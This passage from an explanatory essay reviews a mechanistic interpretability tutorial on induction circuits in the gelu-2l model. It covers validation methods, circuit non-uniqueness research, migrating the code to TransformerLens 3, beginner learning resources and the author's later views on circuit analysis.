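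Path patching tests the connection between 0.2 and 1.6 directly. An ordinary patch to 0.2 affects everything after it, including the layer 0 MLP and every head in layer 1, whereas path patching changes only what one chosen component receives. One would compute the key of 1.6 at pos5 as if 0.2 had produced its corrupted output, and leave every other input clean. If most of the preference for "Hart" disappeared, 0.2 would be acting through 1.6, but if little changed, it might be acting through 1.1 or the MLP. Applying the same procedure to 0.1 and the query of 1.6 would test the duplicate token route.

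Composition scores use only the model's weights and need no prompt. Let W_QK be the product of a head's query and key matrices, and W_OV the product of its value and output matrices. For the two proposed connections, Elhage and colleagues' formulas are:

```
K-composition, 0.2 to 1.6:
‖W_QK(1.6) · W_OV(0.2)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(1.6)‖ · ‖W_OV(0.2)‖ )

Q-composition, 0.1 to 1.6:
‖W_QK(1.6)ᵀ · W_OV(0.1)‖ / ( ‖W_QK(1.6)‖ · ‖W_OV(0.1)‖ )
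```

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means that the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape, since even those overlap somewhat. A bug in their software made their original diagram of these scores wrong. The corrected diagram still linked the previous token head to the induction heads, but showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. In gelu-2l the scores would be even less conclusive, because they leave out anything that passes through the layer 0 MLP.

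A high K-composition score or a successful path patch would not show whether the match uses the name or the position that head 0.2 writes. To test this, one could hold the attention patterns fixed and change the position vector that 0.2 copies from pos4, but not the one that 0.1 copies. This would break position matching, because the two position labels would no longer agree, but not name matching. The patterns must be fixed because a previous token head's attention also depends on position.

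### Whether one layer could do the task

Heimersheim writes that solving the task in a single layer is "fundamentally impossible", because pos11 has no way to find the surname without information from an earlier layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a related but more limited result. Their task is induction on any sequence of length n, always using the most recent earlier match. They showed that a one-layer transformer needs

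```
h · m · p ≥ c · n
```

where h is the number of heads, m is the embedding dimension, p is the number of bits of precision and c is a constant. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the transformer into a way to send messages. Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has the number of the one bit he needs. If only Alice can send a message, she must send at least k bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob needs. Sanford and colleagues place Alice's bits at every second position in a sequence. Bob fills the positions between them, with a question mark just before the bit he needs. The sequence ends with another question mark. Solving the induction task at the end of this sequence gives Bob his bit.

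In a one-layer model, each of Alice's tokens contributes to attention independently of the tokens next to it. Alice can therefore add up the contributions and send Bob only the totals, which take about h · m · p bits. If the model always gives the right answer, those totals must contain at least k bits, so the model has to grow with the sequence. A second layer avoids this limit because the first layer can mark each of Alice's tokens with the one before it.

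The theorem supports Heimersheim's explanation for long sequences, but his example has only twelve tokens and the model has a width of 512, so the bound doesn't rule out a one-layer solution. A one-layer model could complete the example sentence by always attending six places back, or by copying the only surname in the prompt. Copying the surname would even pass the tutorial's test of "Hart" against "Carroll", since each prompt contains only one of them.

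### Whether the circuit is unique

Even if heads 0.2 and 1.6 passed every check above, the model might contain other circuits for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per subnetwork. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. These were tiny MLPs without attention, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

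*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections sufficient for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same ones. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each completed the task with 100% accuracy when all other connections were set to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that backup heads don't explain this, because backups become active only after damage, whereas these circuits coexist in normal operation. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the intact model uses, because setting almost every connection to zero puts the model in a very unusual state, and an optimiser that searches for a sufficient subnetwork may find one that the full model hardly relies on.

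Results from a single prompt can also fail to transfer. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuits from two examples of indirect object identification shared only about 13% of their combined connections. Using the first example's circuit on the second made the model favour the wrong name. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same instability when researchers paraphrase their prompts or swap in equivalent examples.

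Whole heads seem more stable than individual connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested five language models and found that largely the same components recur across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Since Heimersheim works with whole heads, head 1.6 is likely to matter for other prompts of this kind, as Kissane and colleagues' results also suggest. But its importance in one sentence doesn't prove that it has a specialised role, since it may also matter for unrelated tasks.

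Heimersheim suspects that head 0.1 supports a second route to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews several earlier cases in which models ran different algorithms for one task in parallel. The tutorial's evidence is consistent with gelu-2l doing the same, and it supports the claim that heads 0.2 and 1.6 form an induction circuit more strongly than the claim that they form the only one.

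## Running the tutorial today and choosing among beginner resources

Most of the missing checks need only a few more lines of code, but the library the tutorial uses has changed. TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, replaced `HookedTransformer`, the class Heimersheim uses to load his models, with `TransformerBridge`. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the old class ran a separate reimplementation of each model, so every new architecture took a lot of work and any difference from the original was a possible bug. The new class keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and attaches hooks to it.

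The old class still works in all 3.x versions. Larson, the library's primary maintainer, intends to remove it in the next major version but gave no date. A reader who only wants to follow the tutorial can leave the code alone and stop the installer from moving to version 4:

```
!pip install "transformer_lens~=3.0"
```

If the tutorial's import of `utils` fails, `from transformer_lens import utilities as utils` may work, because TransformerLens now uses that line in its own source code.

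### Moving the code to TransformerBridge

Anyone who wants to keep using the code after version 3 has to change how it loads the model and a few other lines:

| Purpose | Tutorial | TransformerLens 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Import | `from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer` | `from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge` |
| Loading call | `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained(...)` | `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(...)` |
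| Model name | `"gpt2-small"` | `"openai-community/gpt2"` |
| Stream before layer 0 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` |
| Stream after layer 6 | `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.6.hook_out` |
| Weight processing | Automatic | `model.enable_compatibility_mode()` |
| Separate head outputs | `model.cfg.use_attn_result = True` | `model.set_use_attn_result(True)` |
| List of parameters | `model.named_parameters()` | `model.tl_named_parameters()` |

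The tutorial's main calls, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`, stay the same. The old hook names still work, though Larson may drop them in version 4. Later 3.x versions restored some loading options that 3.0 lacked, such as splitting a model across several GPUs, but the tutorial doesn't need them.

Weight processing is the change most likely to confuse someone comparing results. `HookedTransformer` rewrites a model's weights when it loads them, to make the internal values easier to analyse without changing the predictions. `TransformerBridge` leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which makes four changes by default.

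One of them concerns LayerNorm, a step that standardises each vector before a layer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale w and bias b. If x̂ is the standardised vector, and the next layer multiplies by W and adds c, the library can move w and b into that layer:

```
(w ⊙ x̂ + b) · W + c  =  x̂ · (diag(w) · W) + (b · W + c)
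```

The library also removes the mean from everything that a layer writes to the residual stream. This changes the numbers in the stream, but LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean anyway, so later layers receive the same input. The library also centres the final linear map, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and leaves the softmax output unchanged. Finally, it moves the bias in each head's value vectors into the attention layer's output bias. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the bias contributes the same vector wherever the head attends.

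As a result, the same prompt can give different activations and logits in the two classes even though the probabilities agree. The tutorial's plots should look the same in both, because a shift shared by all the logits cancels in the logit difference. Composition scores, however, are affected because they compare weight matrices directly, and unprocessed matrices leave out the scale that LayerNorm applies.

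Processing also matters for the one exercise in the post, in which readers work out what they can learn about common tokens from the biases in `unembed.b_U`. GPT-2 has no such biases until the library moves the bias of the last LayerNorm into the final linear map, so a reader who skips compatibility mode will have nothing to interpret.

### Problems with head patching

The residual stream experiments are easy to move to the new class, but the head experiments are riskier. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, `set_use_attn_result` makes each head's output available. But TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the old name `hook_result` as an alias for an array with no head dimension, which would be the combined output of the whole layer. If the alias points there, the tutorial's index `[:, :, head, :]` raises an error. The shorter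 `[:, :, head]` is worse because it runs without an error but replaces a single number at each position instead of a head's output. Printing the cached array's shape would rule this out if the result for GPT-2 small is 1 × 12 × 12 × 768, as it should be.

The same page shows the attention pattern without a batch dimension. If the cached pattern has that shape, `[0]` in Heimersheim's plotting code will select head 0 instead of the first prompt, so this shape needs checking too.

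It is also unclear whether gelu-2l loads through the bridge. The two classes have separate lists of supported models, as TransformerLens' *Model Tables* explains. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.neel_solu_old module* covers some of Nanda's other toy models, but this doesn't settle the question for gelu-2l. The library has a function that does:

```
TransformerBridge.check_model_support("NeelNanda/GELU_2L512W_C4_Code")
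```

The tutorial's findings about individual heads all come from gelu-2l, so `HookedTransformer` is the safer choice for a first run. Larson recommends the bridge for new work, and switching to it makes sense when moving on to newer models.

### Running out of memory

One reader told StefanHex that the notebook crashed on Colab because the GPU ran out of memory, and shared a refactored version that fixes this. The code in the post suggests a likely cause. PyTorch normally keeps the intermediate values of each run in case the user wants to compute gradients. The patching loop stores its scores in one array without detaching them from those values, so memory can fill up over the 156 runs of the first sweep. TransformerLens' demo notebook avoids this with one line near the top:

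```
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
```

With larger models, passing `names_filter` to `run_with_cache` also helps by limiting the cache to the values an experiment needs. Separate head outputs use a lot of memory, so it helps to leave them off until the head experiments.

### How readers received it

There is little evidence of the tutorial's influence. The early comments on *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* are short and grateful. One reader, who was preparing for SERI MATS, the programme in which Heimersheim wrote the post, found it "immensely helpful". The Effective Altruism Forum also listed his one-hour talk based on the post. None of this shows how many people finished the tutorial or went on to do research.

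The most notable endorsement is from Nanda, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which he wrote for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research. For participants who wanted to analyse toy language models, he recommended a "draft write-up" by Heimersheim on how to do so, probably an early version of this tutorial. As of June 2026, the learning resources in TransformerLens' README do not include the tutorial, though the README lists Heimersheim and Janiak's work on Python docstrings among its examples of research.

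### Other material for beginners

In his quickstart, Nanda also promises useful work within a weekend. Participants watch an hour-long video about transformers, skim the TransformerLens demo notebook, pick one of Nanda's 200 open problems and look things up when they get stuck. Nanda warns those who choose toy language models not to expect to finish anything. The quickstart suits people who learn best with a problem of their own, but they have to work out which experiment to try first. Heimersheim shows them where to start, with an example in which each experiment determines the next.

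Nanda's fuller advice at the time required much more preparation. He wanted newcomers to train a small network in PyTorch, learn transformers thoroughly, and work through a set of exercises by Callum McDougall until they understood 80% of the solutions. Nanda's glossary is for looking up terms along the way.

McDougall's exercises later became part of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. They are the closest substitute for Heimersheim's tutorial, since one set introduces TransformerLens through induction heads. They also include solutions. Heimersheim's only exercise has none, so readers have no easy way to notice a misunderstanding. Another ARENA set reproduces Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification and teaches path patching, the technique that could test whether head 0.2 acts through head 1.6.

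The TransformerLens demo notebook is a reference to the library's features, and it points readers to McDougall for a gentler introduction. It is still a good companion to the tutorial because it includes two things that Heimersheim leaves out, a denoising patching experiment and code for the random-token test of induction heads. The notebook runs that test on GPT-2 small, but the same code would test head 1.6 if the model name were changed to gelu-2l.

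The tutorial is most useful early on, for someone who understands transformers and wants to see how a researcher investigates a behaviour from start to finish. It is too short to be a course, so ARENA is better for anyone who wants practice with feedback, and its exercises on indirect object identification are a natural next step. Heimersheim suggests trying the methods on a different example or on one of Nanda's open problems, which he says are a bit harder.

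### What newcomers learn now

In their 2024 paper on activation patching, Heimersheim and Nanda recommended ARENA and the glossary to readers who needed an introduction. The TransformerLens README also recommends both, along with Nanda's guide to getting started.

By September 2025 Nanda was advising newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. He still considered activation patching essential, and expected learners to be able to code it themselves on a simple model like GPT-2 small. The core technique of Heimersheim's tutorial has therefore aged well, but Nanda now gives three others the same priority:

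- Linear probes are simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal values contain a particular piece of information.
- Sparse autoencoders split those values into features, as in the work by Kissane and colleagues on gelu-2l. Learners need to know how to use one, but not how to train one.
- Maximum activating examples are the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature, which researchers read to guess what it represents.

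Patching a surname works in the tutorial because Heimersheim already knows what information to look for. When a researcher doesn't know, sparse autoencoders and maximum activating examples can help, but the tutorial doesn't cover them.

Nanda also urges learners to use language models for coding and explanations, and to give them the relevant paper or library source code as context. An AI assistant with the TransformerLens migration guide could probably do most of the conversion described above, so having the code in 50 lines is less of an advantage than it was in 2023. Knowing what a correct result looks like is more useful, because many patching mistakes produce a plausible plot instead of an error.

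A weekend with the tutorial is also much less practice than Heimersheim now expects from people he supervises. In 2026 he mentored two projects in the Pivotal fellowship, a nine-week research programme in London, and asked most applicants to have spent more than 40 hours on related projects. But he encouraged researchers and engineers from other fields, such as a postdoc in neuroscience, to apply even without much interpretability experience, perhaps partly because he moved from astronomy himself. The tutorial is meant only to get readers started, so the 40-hour guideline gives a better idea of how much practice comes before supervised research.

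### Heimersheim's later view of circuits

Both Nanda and Heimersheim have become more doubtful about explaining large models circuit by circuit. Nanda now thinks the hope of completely reverse engineering a model is "basically doomed". In his view, models have some high-level structure that people can understand and a very long tail of progressively less important heuristics. Heimersheim expects complexity to make full circuit analysis gradually worse as models grow, though he thinks researchers would probably notice the decline. The tutorial is a small example of this problem, since he switched from GPT-2 small to a two-layer model when he found that the mechanism was spread over several layers.

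As a shortcut, Heimersheim has proposed listing the features active in a model at a given moment without working out the circuits that connect them. For the Alex Hart prompt, this would mean establishing that the model represents "the token before this is Alex" at pos5, but not which head wrote it there. He argues that a complete list, with good theoretical reasons to believe it contains the right features, would come close to mind-reading and could give people substantial confidence that a model is aligned.

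He wants to find these features by nudging a model's internal values in different directions and measuring how strongly it responds. Like the tutorial's method, this intervenes on activations, but it needs no corrupted prompt or prior guess about what the model represents. One of his mentees tested the idea by fitting the responses with a mathematical norm whose exponent would be 2 if the model treated all directions alike. The exponent was 2.3 for directions that researchers already associate with features, while random directions showed no such effect.

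The difference is small, and the measure cannot yet discover features by itself. When the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponent, they found pathological ones. Critics also question whether a model's true features are directions in its activations. Heimersheim replies that their arguments mostly apply to methods that learn features from a dataset of activations, and his approach largely avoids learning from such a dataset.

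A simpler option would be to list the active neurons. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Heimersheim welcomed the evidence that many neurons have a clearer meaning than people thought, but he doubts that neurons are enough. Language models seem to carry out more independent computations than they have neurons, so he expects each computation to involve many neurons. He also worries that the field overestimates how much it understands.

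Heimersheim still sees value in some circuits research. He supports work on transformers with deliberately sparse circuits, because a working language model that people could interpret completely would give researchers known answers to test their other methods against.
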